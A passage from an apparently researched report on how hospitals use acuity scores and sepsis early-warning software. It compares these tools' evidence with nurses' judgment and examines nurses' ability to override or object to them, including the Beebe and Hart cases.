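Some care never reaches the chart because nobody had time to give it. A nurse who can't help a patient walk has no walk to record, and a score that depends on completed tasks will rate the patient as needing less help. Craig Cedotal, a pediatric cancer nurse at Kaiser in Oakland, told Hwang that Epic's figure was "more a snapshot of what we've done" than a measure of need. Epic's use of medical orders should protect against some of this, since an order for a check every two hours stays in the record even if the nurse is late.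 But much nursing care doesn't need an order.

The evidence that late charting distorts acuity scores is stronger than the evidence that understaffing causes late charting. Womack and colleagues list delayed charting as one possible reason their scores differed from nurses' opinions. UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* reports that nurses who investigated disputed scores found late or missing entries among the causes, but it does not say how many of the disputes were caused by charting.

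Hospitals mostly respond by asking for better charting. Children's Minnesota tells staff that accurate scores require complete, real-time documentation. Kelsey Jones coordinates the Patient Acuity Nursing Tool at Sentara Health, a system of 12 hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina. In AACN's *Nursing Workload Tool to Assist With Unit Staffing*, she says the score reflects the work better when nurses are more precise about what they document and how often. She is right about how the software works, but relying on better charting makes safe staffing depend on paperwork that nurses are least able to finish when they most need help.

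### Work that earns no points

Prompt charting doesn't help if the software gives the work no weight. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a Kaiser nurse in San Francisco, teaches patients throughout their stay, but she told Hwang that Epic awards points for education only when a discharge is under way. Cedotal described hours of preparation and double-checking for children's chemotherapy, much of it done before the child is on the unit to be scored. Other Kaiser nurses said the system undercounts infusions of immunoglobulin (antibodies from donated blood), which need constant monitoring.

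Nurses also spend time comforting frightened patients and talking with families, and they may not write it down. The UCLA nurses found that missing notes on psychosocial care explained some of the scores that looked wrong. Ida Anderson, a director of nursing there, said the share of scores that matched nurses' views fell from 98 percent after the first year to just under 90 percent in 2024. She took this as a sign that nurses had thought of more things they needed to document. Documenting more is a sensible way to improve the tool, but it also means nurses have to chart more of their work before it can count toward staffing.

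Some of the workload comes from the unit rather than from any patient. Womack and colleagues mention how often call bells ring, the mix of skills on the shift and whether the unit has a secretary that day. *They don’t know what it’s really like*, a 2025 study of hospital cardiac nurses, calls patient-focused measures a narrow way of understanding workload. A unit with no secretary and two new graduates can get the same score as one with a full, experienced team.

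### California's minimum and what lies above it

California's fixed ratios apply "at all times" under *Nursing Service Staff*, and hospitals may not average them over a shift, so a low acuity score can't reduce staffing below them. Twenty-four patients require at least 12 licensed nurses in intensive care, eight on a step-down unit, six on a telemetry unit (for continuous heart monitoring) and five on a medical-surgical ward. A charge nurse counts toward the ratio only while caring for patients. The staff a hospital adds above the minimum because of acuity can include people without a nursing licence, so a higher score doesn't always add a nurse.

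In the step-down example, the legal ratio would stop the decline at eight nurses. Only the acuity system requires the ninth and tenth, so the accuracy of its score matters most in that range.

Hospitals must also document, for every shift, how many staff the system required, how many worked and the difference between the two. The California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022) tells members that the state checks both the ratios and the classification system. These checks should expose a hospital that ignores its own scores. But if late charting has lowered the requirement from ten nurses to nine, and nine work, the paperwork shows no shortage.

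The yearly review committee is responsible for correcting a system that is consistently wrong. The California Code of Regulations has the nursing administrator appoint the committee. It doesn't give nurses or their union a right to choose the members, or explain how the committee decides. If the committee votes by majority and direct-care nurses hold exactly half the seats, the legal minimum, they can block a finding that the system is accurate but need at least one other vote to force a change. The code also requires testing more than once a year if the patients, the skills of the staff or the way they deliver care have changed enough, which could help nurses on a unit whose patients have become sicker.

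### England's Safer Nursing Care Tool

In most acute hospitals in England, the nurse in charge of a ward sorts its patients at least once a day into five groups, by how ill they are and how much they depend on nursing. Each group has a multiplier, which is the number of full-time posts needed to care for one such patient around the clock, allowing for holidays, study and sickness. The posts include both registered nurses and nursing assistants.

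*Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data* (Meredith, Saville and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 1.64 posts per patient at one English hospital. A ward of 24 such patients would need about 39 posts. Taking out the 22 percent allowance for absence and spreading each post's 37.5-hour week over seven days leaves about 173 hours of care a day, or 7.2 per patient. The tool was designed to set how many people a ward should employ. Many hospitals now also use it to judge whether today's shift has enough staff, which is harder because there are no other days to average out an unusual one.

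The tool's guidance tells hospitals to use professional judgment as well, and good evidence supports doing so. *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020) compared the tool's recommendations with reports from the nurses in charge of 81 medical and surgical units in four hospitals over a year. For each hour of registered nursing per patient per day that a unit fell short of the recommended level, the odds that the nurse in charge said she had enough staff for good care fell by 11 percent, and the odds that she reported care left undone rose by 14 percent. The tool does seem to measure something real, though the agreement may be closer because the same nurses supplied both the ratings and the opinions.

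However, the researchers found no point at which staffing became sufficient. Units already above the tool's recommended number still did better with more staff, so the findings don't establish that number as the right one. Nurses on surgical units had 46 percent lower odds of reporting enough staff than those on medical or mixed units with the same shortfall. One specialist hospital staffed its units about 50 percent above the tool's recommendation. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that measurement can supplement professional judgment but not replace it.

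In the English method, nurses rate patients by hand, so late charting doesn't affect the ratings. But Meredith and colleagues estimate that rating a 30-bed ward three times a day could take a senior nurse up to half an hour. They also suspect that some wards rate patients too high in the hope of getting more staff. Nearly 60 percent of ratings on general and high-care wards were in the category for stable patients who depend heavily on nurses, though such patients also tend to stay longer and so get rated more often.

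The team therefore built a model to predict the ward's rating from data such as patients' ages, diagnoses, transfers between wards and vital signs on admission. Its average error was 4.9 percent, or about half a nurse in ten. Because it doesn't use nurses' notes on the care they give, it should be less vulnerable to Kennedy's cycle than a system that counts charted tasks. But it tended to underestimate the heaviest workloads, especially on the surgical high-care and kidney transplant units. American nurses make a similar complaint about their own systems.

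### How well the scores match the work

Researchers have studied staffing tools for decades without finding much evidence in their favor. A 1973 review with a bibliography of more than 1,000 studies called all the methods weak. By 1982 another had counted over 400 systems. Griffiths and colleagues reviewed newer studies and found no reason to prefer any particular tool. Patients seemed to benefit when a tool led a hospital to hire more nurses, but there was no evidence that tools helped hospitals make better use of the nurses they had. In 2025, *Development of a Data-Based Method for Predicting Nursing Workload* still described many of the tools as lacking robust methods that work across different settings.

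A tool can rank patients well by how much care they need and still give the wrong number of nurses. Griffiths and colleagues found that different systems often rank patients similarly but produce very different staffing estimates. Suppose one tool gives two patients four and six hours of care, and another gives them eight and twelve. Both rank the patients in the same order, but the second tool calls for twice as many nurses. Validators who report that a tool correlates well with another measure have usually tested only the ranking.

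Each year, UCLA has nurses rank their patients from most to least difficult, and staff check whether the acuity scores follow the same order. The hospital presents this check as a success. In 2024, 174 of 1,467 surveys showed a mismatch, so about 88 percent agreed, above the hospital's target of 80 percent. In the National Nurses United survey, by contrast, 69 percent of nurses whose employers use such systems said the scores did not match their assessments. Both results could be true, because UCLA's check compares only the order of patients, and a score can put a nurse's four patients in the right order while understating the work that all four require. The UCLA nurses also reported the scores themselves, so the scores may have influenced their rankings.

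Womack and colleagues avoided that problem by hiding Epic's scores from nurses. Over 12 weeks, 454 nurses on six units gave 2,521 ratings of whether their assignments were appropriate, each four hours into a shift. Higher scores went with lower satisfaction, as they should, but the correlations ranged only from −0.09 to −0.23. Even the strongest accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in how nurses rated their assignments, and on two units the correlation could have been due to chance.

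That is a weak result for Epic, although the study may understate how well the tool works. Nearly 95 percent of the ratings were favorable, which left little dissatisfaction for the scores to predict. Some nurses may not have wanted to complain to the charge nurse, who was collecting the answers and had probably made the assignment. The hospital also had not yet adjusted Epic's standard rules to its own units. Still, a hospital that let the tool determine staffing with those settings would have had little basis for trusting the numbers.

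Kaiser also asks its nurses to check Epic's acuity scores each year. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Enhancing care precision with EPIC Validation leadership*, nurses on four units in 2024 validated scores for three patients per shift, whom they chose from their own assignments, so they could have picked clear cases. Kaiser Permanente's *Epic Acuity* describes a different approach in Santa Rosa, where the hospital asked nurses to survey every patient on every shift for two weeks and made it a race between units, with a cart of coffee and snacks. Nurses completed 2,568 surveys, up from 816 the year before. More surveys should give a better picture, but Kaiser's account doesn't include how often the nurses agreed with the scores.

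### Whether scores make assignments fairer

The best argument for acuity scores is that they help divide the work among the nurses who are there. Nurses with four patients each can have very unequal workloads. Without a shared measure, the charge nurse has to rely on memory and on what colleagues tell her, and nurses may suspect her of favoring friends. A score gives everyone the same starting point and covers patients she hasn't seen. At UCLA, charge nurse Mary Gay Dacquel said the score helped her distribute patients more efficiently.

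Houston Methodist's *Workload Score Column Now Available* tells charge nurses that the number doesn't replace their clinical discretion. Upstate's software can propose a full set of assignments at the start of a shift, but the hospital calls them suggestions. This makes sense because the charge nurse knows things the score leaves out, such as who is new and which rooms are far apart.

It is less clear that scores make assignments fairer than a good charge nurse would alone. Bacon, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Nursing Workload Intensity Staffing Model*, asked nurses before and after a hospital introduced a points-based tool whether patients were equally distributed. The average answer barely changed, from 3.7 before to 3.6 after. Patient falls declined, including falls that caused injury. That would be an important benefit if the tool caused it, but a before-and-after comparison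 can't rule out other explanations. At Oregon, most nurses were satisfied with their assignments before anyone on the unit could see a score.

Fair assignments also don't solve a shortage. On the step-down unit with nine nurses, a charge nurse could use the scores to give each of them 13.3 hours of work, which is more than any of them could finish. The hospitals' case for consistency is reasonable, but nurses who protest over these systems mainly object to the total workload.

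### Correcting a score before the shift ends

Hospitals differ in who may correct a score. At Upstate, managers and nursing supervisors can adjust a patient's acuity level, and the change lasts 24 hours. The presentation doesn't list charge nurses or bedside nurses among those who can, so a nurse who thinks a score is too low would have to persuade a manager or supervisor, who may not have seen the patient.

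At Children's Minnesota, the charge nurse can add a "patient event" herself when a child needs one-to-one care, and the software increases the child's care hours. In the guide's example, a behavioral health patient's need for a bedside assistant adds eight hours. The charge nurse can also record an emergency afterwards, so that managers know why the unit struggled. The hospital staffs from its matrix, though, so the extra hours support a request for help but don't automatically bring more staff. For something unexpected, she still contacts the staffing coordinator or the nursing supervisor.

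Under UMass Memorial's *ICU Acuity Tool Certification Template* (2016), the charge nurse enters the description that best fits the patient in the expert opinion of the registered nurse who most recently cared for him, rather than adding up points. She can do this during the shift as well as at the change of shift. The nurse's judgment therefore produces the score, and the hospital treats the entry as the justification for adjusting staff. Under Massachusetts rules, if an intensive care nurse decides that a patient's condition calls for a different ratio from the one the tool indicates, the nurse manager or a designee settles the disagreement, consulting other nurses on the unit as appropriate. Whoever settles it can change that shift's assignments.

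A correction brings help on the same shift only if someone enters it in time, the hospital staffs from the corrected figure, and a nurse is available. A supervisor who agrees at ten at night that a patient needs constant attention may have nobody to send until morning. In California, the correction is still worth making because it raises the number of staff the system required for that shift, and the hospital then has to record the shortage.

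## Nurses' judgment and the scores compared

How much authority nurses should have to overrule a score depends partly on how often they would be right. This is hard to check for acuity scores, because no later event shows how many hours of care a patient needed. Risk scores are easier to test, because researchers can see whether a patient went to intensive care in the next day and compare that with what the nurse and the software each predicted.

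### What a nurse's worry predicts

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) write in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* that nurses often recognize that a patient is getting worse through intuition rather than routine measurement. The accuracy of a nurse's worry matters because it alone can be enough reason to call the rapid-response team.

In *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues had nurses on four medical and surgical units at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again whenever it changed. The forms covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift). Nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who did not know the ratings confirmed 380 of them, or 77 percent. No sepsis model in the earlier table comes near that,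 but the reviewers applied a broader test than sepsis. They asked whether the patient was getting significantly worse and would have benefited from a physician at the bedside. The ratings also ranked patients well by their risk of moving to intensive care within 24 hours, with an area under the curve of at least 0.92. That risk was 0.15 percent per patient-day overall and 5.8 percent at the highest level of worry.

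These figures somewhat overstate how well the nurses predicted. The reviewers looked only at cases that a nurse had flagged, so the study could not count patients whom nurses missed and who got better without an emergency call or transfer. Nurses also helped cause the events they were predicting. When their worry rating rose to 2 or more during a shift, they called a physician or other provider at least 93 percent of the time, and a call makes a transfer to intensive care more likely.

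*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) lists nine indicators of a nurse's worry about a patient: breathing, circulation, temperature, mental state, agitation, pain, an unexpected course, the patient's own report of not feeling well, and the nurse's subjective impression. Nurses on three surgical wards of a Dutch teaching hospital used them to score 3,522 patients, of whom 102 later died unexpectedly or made an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care. The nine indicators predicted these outcomes with an area under the curve of 0.85, compared with 0.86 for an early warning score that used only vital signs. Combining the indicators, the nurse's general worry and the vital-signs score raised it to 0.91.

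A much smaller Belgian comparison favored the nurses more strongly. *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) tested a scale of nine things a nurse can see, such as restlessness, a staring gaze or a change in skin color, against the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives points for abnormal vital signs. NEWS is a strong benchmark. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters, and only one, a machine-learning model, did better than NEWS.

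The Belgian nurses filled in the scale for 313 patients, and ten of those patients died, needed the resuscitation team or had an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The last row of the table combines the published counts with the researchers' analysis of when using both tools was worthwhile.

| Flagged if | Patients flagged | Of the ten, caught | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
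| Nurses' scale is 5 or more | 31 | 9 | 29% |
| NEWS is 5 or more | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Either is 5 or more | 38 | 10 | 26% |

The nurses' scale caught seven patients whom NEWS missed, and NEWS caught one whom the nurses' scale missed. There were only ten events, however, so one more miss would have lowered the share caught by the nurses' scale from 90 percent to 80. Nurses completed the scale when they could or when they were worried, so these were probably not typical patients. The same nurses measured the vital signs used to calculate NEWS, so their judgment already included the score's information.

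Judgment alone can miss patients whom a score would catch. *Use of prehospital early warning scores to predict short‐term mortality* covers a study in which ambulance crews' judgment identified 62 percent of the patients who went on to have a serious event and correctly passed over 94 percent of the others. Adding a vital-signs score caught more of the sick patients but produced more false alarms. Across these studies, people and scores miss different patients. A hospital that replaces nurses' worry with a score is therefore likely to miss some patients the nurses would have caught, and a nurse who ignores the score will miss others.

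### CONCERN and the pattern of nurses' charting

Nurses record their worries, but few other people read them. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* describes how nurses leave comments throughout the electronic record, which has no good equivalent of the colored sheet a nurse could once put at the front of a paper chart. CONCERN, an early warning system from researchers at Columbia University and other institutions, tries to detect these worries from how nurses chart. A worried nurse checks her patient more often than the rules require and writes more down. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* gives the example of a white blood count at two in the morning, which is informative whatever the result because someone wanted the test at that hour.

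Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the CONCERN early warning system in 74 acute and intensive care units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024; published in Nature Medicine in 2025). In half of the units, chosen at random, nurses and physicians saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name and could open it to see what the rating was based on. In the other half, the icon stayed hidden. The software updated the rating every hour but showed it only after a patient's first 24 hours in hospital.

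The analysis included 60,893 hospital stays. On the units with the icon, 181 patients (0.55 percent) died, compared with 265 (0.95 percent) on the others. NEJM Journal Watch calculates this as one death avoided for every 250 patients. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the risk of dying at any given time was 36 percent lower on the units with the icon. The average stay there was 6.6 days rather than 7.2, and the risk of sepsis was 7.5 percent lower. Unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25 percent more likely, which Rossetti and colleagues interpret as patients getting there earlier, while treatment could still help. They found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions.

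A reduction of a third in deaths is surprisingly large for an icon that nobody had to act on. The analysis could exaggerate it because the researchers followed each patient only to the first bad event, so a patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. By the adjusted ratios, units with the icon had about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more unexpected transfers than they would have had without it. The uncounted deaths could shrink the benefit, but they would cancel it only if nearly all of those extra transferred patients died, which is unlikely. Patients also moved between units with and without the icon, and staff knew which kind they were working on.

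CONCERN left authority over decisions with nurses and physicians, and hospital policies on when to escalate were the same in both trial groups. Its icon showed physicians a nurse's concern without a phone call, and physicians could also see which factors had produced it. Duke's nurses could not give doctors such an explanation when they phoned.

CONCERN also depends on nurses having some freedom over when they check patients and write notes. If a hospital dictated all of those times, worried and unworried nurses would chart alike, and the software would have little to tell them apart by. Late charting, which can distort acuity scores, could also make a worried nurse look unworried. The trial still showed a benefit, even though it ran from 2020 to 2022, when many hospitals were badly short of nurses.

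### What happened when hospitals switched on sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts have been in use for years, but Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarizes trials, describes the earlier evidence that they help patients as inconsistent and often not randomized. The largest exception is SCREEN, a randomized trial on 45 wards in five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes a design in which the software calculated alerts on every ward but showed them to nobody for the first two months. Every two months, it then began showing them on five more wards, in random order, until it showed them on all 45. Because the hidden alerts kept running, the researchers knew which patients on the comparison wards would have set one off.

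*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes an alert that went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team. The bedside nurse and a physician each had to acknowledge it. In the results, published in JAMA in March 2025, patients on wards with visible alerts had a 15 percent lower relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days.

This is strong evidence that alerts can help, and it comes from one of the simplest kinds of software. The alert used qSOFA, a rule with three checks (fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state) that a nurse can do without a computer. One weakness of the design is that every ward moved from hidden to visible alerts over time, so any other improvement in those months could look like an effect of the alerts. The researchers allowed for this in their analysis, but the pandemic made those months unusual,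 and some of the wards took COVID-19 patients.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a smaller randomized trial of a machine-learning alert in an emergency department in Thailand. With the alert, 68 percent of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60 percent without it. In the studies pooled in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, alerts were associated with a 19 percent lower risk of death.

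The COMPOSER study, from two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health, bears more directly on nurses, because they received the alert and decided whether to escalate. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, sent the alerts to nurses partly because they open charts more often than physicians do. Nurses could answer that they would notify the physician immediately, that treatment was already under way, or that they did not suspect infection. To reduce false alarms, the software marks a patient as "indeterminate" if the data differ too much from the cases it was trained on. Each nurse got an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and nurses closed only 5.9 percent of alerts without answering.

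This non-randomized study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before the launch with 1,152 in the five months after. Deaths in hospital fell from 10.3 percent to 9.5 percent, equivalent to about nine fewer deaths among the later patients. The headline figure of 22 fewer deaths comes from a statistical model, which projected that mortality would have risen to 11.4 percent without the alert. The low end of the plausible range for that projection was 9.8 percent, just above the actual rate. Mortality improved significantly at one of the two hospitals but not the other. The study makes a decent case that the alert helped, but a single bad winter in the comparison could change the size of the effect considerably.

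Among patients who turned out to have sepsis, antibiotics came sooner when the nurse answered that she would notify the physician. For an 80-year-old man with typical illnesses, the researchers' model predicts antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse gave that answer and 14.5 hours after arrival if she answered that she suspected no infection. The nurses who suspected no infection were wrong in hindsight, and a delay of nearly seven hours is serious. But their patients were probably the hard cases, whose sepsis a physician might also have missed. Boussina and colleagues did not study flagged patients without sepsis, so the results don't measure the benefit of a nurse's correct "no", such as sparing a patient needless antibiotics.

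Johns Hopkins's TREWS system takes a similar approach but relies on a provider to confirm each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts across five hospitals over two years. Staff entered an evaluation for 89 percent of them and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those. At clinicians' request, the version used at the study hospital sent an alert only after a sign of organ damage. This reduces warning time but makes staff more likely to believe the alerts.

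The main TREWS outcome study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. Those whose alert a provider confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the rest, after adjustment for how sick they were on arrival. Because every patient had an alert, the study compares quick with slow responses and cannot show what would have happened without the software. It also did not randomize response speed. Doctors confirm alerts quickly when the sepsis is obvious or when they are having a quiet night. Either could improve the patient's chances regardless of the alert, and adjusting for severity removes only some of that difference.

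### When the software follows the clinicians

An alert is most useful to a nurse if it comes before she or the physician suspects a problem. In 2024, University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model with this in mind. Its area under the curve was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the figure dropped to 0.63 when the researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

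The likely mechanism is that some of the model's inputs, such as laboratory results and medicines, exist only because a clinician ordered them. Once a physician orders a lactate test or starts an antibiotic, the record reflects her suspicion, and a model can learn that patients with such orders often have sepsis. The nurse then receives an alert based on what the team already suspects.

The numbers don't fully support the commentary's conclusion that the model had learned "clinician suspicion, not physiology". Sepsis is harder to recognize in its early hours, so any method, including a nurse's judgment, should do worse on early data alone. Still, the reason matters less to a nurse than the fact that the model added almost nothing when she could most use help.

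Results from elsewhere are similar. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits in 2023 to two county emergency departments that used the first version. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis. Counting only alerts within six hours, the model caught 14.7 percent of cases. With the second version, Tuttle and colleagues got an area under the curve of 0.86 when they judged each patient by the highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately. A nurse looking at a score can't know whether it will be the patient's highest.

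CONCERN also learns from what clinicians do, as its developers intended, but it picks up nurses' concern and can show it to physicians. A physician who hasn't read a nurse's notes won't know that she made extra checks overnight, whereas the physician who orders an antibiotic already knows about the order, and so, usually, does the nurse who has to give it. An alert that repeats the team's own suspicion can still prompt a slow team to finish the treatment, but it is weak evidence against a nurse who disagrees with it.

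### For and against mandatory escalation

Nurses miss deteriorating patients too, which is the strongest argument for a rule that makes them call for help. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* cites a study of Danish general wards from before eastern Denmark adopted NEWS in 2012. One patient in five developed abnormal vital signs, and these patients were three times as likely to die within 30 days. In half of these cases, the nurses did not know about the abnormal vital signs. Many of them probably lacked the measurement rather than misjudged the patient. A rule that requires regular checks and a call at a set score addresses both problems.

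A rule also helps nurses who know something is wrong but hesitate to say so. At Mayo, reviewers confirmed 68 percent of the deteriorations flagged by nurses in their first year and 79 percent of those flagged by more experienced ones. A new nurse has good reason to doubt herself, and she may not want to wake a senior doctor at night over a feeling. Even Duke's rapid-response nurses found such calls difficult. If the protocol requires the call, a nurse doesn't have to defend it as her own opinion.

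*Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* draws on focus groups at six Danish hospitals in 2019. Nurses found that the scores helped them spot deterioration and work with other professions, but the lack of flexibility frustrated them. They also feared making mistakes when they modified a score, so some nurses may not welcome the power to change one unless the hospital shares responsibility for the result.

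The argument against mandatory escalation is that unnecessary calls waste time and erode trust. *Abandoning the National Early Warning Score in our district general hospital* (Mylrea Lowndes, Mercer and Robinson, 2014) describes the introduction of NEWS at Torbay Hospital in England. Many more patients qualified for escalation, and staff thought much of it unwarranted. They lost faith in the score to a degree that the paper describes as potentially dangerous. The hospital considered a different score, which rated 36 patients as high risk where NEWS had rated 46. This is a short account of one hospital, based on a single day's audit, but the worry is reasonable because a physician who has had several pointless calls in a night may be slower to respond to the next.

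Staff may also respond without being required to if the alerts are few and believable. COMPOSER nurses responded to about 94 percent of their alerts, and TREWS staff evaluated 89 percent. At one large health system that used the Epic model, staff acknowledged 13 percent of alerts in 2023, according to the 2026 commentary. The systems differ in many other ways, but such a low rate seems a poor reason to impose a stricter rule on nurses.

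Much of the disagreement goes away if hospitals separate calling for a second opinion from starting treatment. A phone call takes a few minutes, and the evidence from Denmark and San Diego suggests that leaving the decision to call entirely to the nurse will sometimes delay care. Fluids and antibiotics can do harm, and might have harmed Hart's dialysis patient. None of the studies of CONCERN, SCREEN, COMPOSER or TREWS tested a rule that required staff to start treatment because of an alert. The lower death rates came from systems in which somebody still decided whether the software was right, so hospitals can't cite those rates to support a protocol like the one at St. Rose.

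Existing guidance gives nurses more freedom to escalate care than to hold back. Haegdorens and colleagues point out that under the NEWS guideline, a professional's concern should always override the score if she thinks the patient needs more care. This default is sensible because missing a dying patient is worse than making an unnecessary call. But if nurses can only add to the calls the score requires, their judgment can only increase the total, and the extra work falls on the same nurses.

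Rules could also oblige physicians to respond to nurses. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, note that early warning systems often include worry as a reason to escalate when other signs are normal, though what counts as worry is not always clear. When Mayo nurses raised their rating to 4, the highest level, they called a provider 98 percent of the time, but the provider came to the bedside in 43 percent of cases. Romero-Brufau and colleagues suggest requiring the team to meet at the bedside when a nurse's worry and an early warning score are together high enough.

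## What a nurse can do when the score looks wrong, and what it can cost

What a nurse can do depends much more on local rules when she thinks a score is too high, or that the treatment it triggers is wrong for her patient, than when she wants to call for help. Nurses and hospitals use "override" for several different acts. The table gives the usual pattern for each, though hospitals vary.

| What the nurse does | Who must agree | What goes on record | Whether care changes |
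|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses an alert with a reason | Usually nobody | Her answer and the time | No treatment starts, and the physician may never hear of the alert |
| Changes a score | Often a charge nurse, manager or supervisor | The new rating | Only if the hospital acts on the new number |
| Skips a protocol step | Nobody beforehand, but she may have to justify it later | A missing step, plus any note she writes | Yes, at once |
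| Gets a physician's approval to skip the step | The physician | The physician's order or note | Yes, once the physician answers |
| Refuses an order | Nobody, but a supervisor can give the task to someone else | Her refusal, in the chart or her personnel file | Only if nobody else carries out the order |
| Accepts an assignment under written objection | Nobody | The objection form | Usually not on that shift |

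### How the overrides work in practice

Emergency nurses at UC San Diego Health can dismiss a COMPOSER sepsis alert themselves. In *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, Gabriel Wardi, who helped introduce the system, explains that these nurses have at most four patients each, while a physician may have more than a dozen. A nurse with eight patients would know less about each one and have a weaker basis for dismissing an alert.

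At UCHealth in Colorado, remote nurses now decide whether a sepsis alert needs the bedside team's attention. According to *UC Health uses remote nurses to monitor AI-driven sepsis alerts*, a summary from the American Organization for Nursing Leadership, bedside staff used to respond to all the alerts, many of them false. Now remote nurses, who monitor up to 500 patients at a time, investigate first and contact the bedside team only if an alert seems to need action. UCHealth credits the program with saving 375 lives a year. The program spares bedside nurses many interruptions, but a remote nurse who dismisses an alert can't touch the patient or smell an infected wound.

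Nurses generally can't type a new number over a risk score, but they can correct the data behind it. MU Health Care, the University of Missouri's hospital system, tells nurses to verify the vital signs after an alert, so a mistyped blood pressure need not lead to treatment (*Sepsis Alert Process Inpatient*, 2017). Some hospitals let charge nurses adjust acuity scores, but Hwang reports that in the National Nurses United survey, 29 percent said they could not override the software's ratings. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for anyone on staff able to override the scheduling system and then works a shift she had asked not to work.

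Skipping a protocol step can be hard because some software starts the step itself. At Missouri, the nurse fills in a form after the alert and records which provider she notified. When she signs the form to show she has checked the alert, the system orders a lactate test under the protocol unless someone has already ordered one. If she thinks the test is pointless, she has to say so before she signs or ask someone to cancel it.

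A nurse is safer with a physician's approval, because she then has an order to follow. But she gets it only if a physician shares her doubts. She can refuse a task without approval, but the charge nurse can then ask a colleague to do it.

Nurses mostly use written objections for staffing problems. A nurse may believe that a low acuity score has left her with too many patients, but if she refused the assignment, they would have no nurse at all. She accepts it and fills in a form stating that she warned her supervisor it was unsafe. The form doesn't get her another nurse, but it may help her if something goes wrong that night. Many nurses' unions supply these forms and use them as evidence in later disputes.

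### Melissa Beebe's blood draw

Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis oncology nurse who questioned the BioButton, also disagreed with a sepsis alert for one of her patients. She was sure the alert was wrong because the software had not accounted for his leukemia, which can by itself cause a very abnormal white blood cell count, a common sign of infection. The Wall Street Journal reported the case in June 2023, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarizes the article.

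Beebe said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for any patient with a sepsis flag. She could override it only with a physician's approval, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew the blood, although this could expose the patient to infection and add to his bill. The test came back negative for sepsis. She told the Journal that she felt "moral distress" at knowing the right thing to do and being unable to do it.

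UC Davis described its rules differently, saying that algorithms are a starting point for assessment and that protocol steps such as taking blood are "recommended but not required". It said a nurse who feels strongly that a step makes no sense should use her clinical judgment and contact the physician, and would not face discipline for an override unless it was "blatantly against standards of care".

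In both accounts, a nurse who disagrees ends up phoning a physician, but the accounts differ over whether she is asking for permission. The exception for blatant breaches offers limited reassurance because the hospital decides afterwards what was blatant. If the patient, a man with leukemia, had turned out to have sepsis, a nurse who had skipped his blood test might have looked reckless. Beebe was a union representative and probably knew the rules better than most of her colleagues, so if she had misunderstood them, others on the unit probably had too. The hospital could have cleared this up by writing "recommended" in the protocol.

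The University of California, which runs UC Davis Health, also argues that such software saves nurses work. It says that emergency nurses for a time had to put every patient through a labor-intensive sepsis protocol, and that a model now helps to "weed out" those who are not seriously at risk. That is a benefit if the model clears most patients, but it doesn't help a nurse whose patient the model has flagged by mistake.

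### Adam Hart's refusal

Beebe complied, but Adam Hart refused to give the woman with the dialysis catheter the fluids that the protocol required, and a physician changed the treatment. Scientific American reported that she received dopamine instead, while the Associated Press account in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reported a slow infusion of fluids. She may have had both. The reports agree on his argument with the charge nurse, but both rely on Hart's account. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374*, an entry in a public collection of AI failures, treats it as a reported episode.

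The alert may well have been right. The woman had dangerously low blood pressure, and neither version establishes whether she had sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment the protocol prescribed for every flagged patient. A perfectly accurate sepsis model would have led to the same instruction, so better software alone would not have prevented the dispute.

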